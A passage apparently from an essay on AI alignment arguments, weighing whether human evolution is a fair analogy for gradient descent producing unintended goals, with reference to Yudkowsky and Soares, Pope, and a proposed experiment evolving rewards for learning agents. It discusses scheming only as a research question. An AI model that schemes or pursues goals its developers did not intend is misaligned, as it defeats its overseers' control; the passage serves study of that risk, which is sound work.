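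Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on a shared mechanism than this suggests. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of their book's online material, they say that any method of growing a superintelligence is likely to run into complications, including some with no parallel in biology. Their conclusion can therefore survive the differences Pope lists. But human evolution then becomes only one illustration of a general claim, which needs other support. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence.

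*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes a closer comparison, since breeders choose which traits to select, much as developers choose training data and rewards. But breeding still acts on genomes, and the animals learn for themselves. Evolving a network's weights directly would remove that difference, but it would also remove the two-level process that Pope blames for the human case. A closer experiment would be to evolve the rewards of agents that learn by gradient descent, then check whether the agents pursue what the evolutionary search selected for.

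Anyone who uses human evolution as evidence about SGD has to assume that results carry over from one optimizer to the other. A failure that appeared under only one of them would count against that assumption. Someone who attributes scheming to a bias peculiar to SGD therefore can't consistently cite human evolution as a precedent, unless a separate cause makes both processes produce unintended goals.
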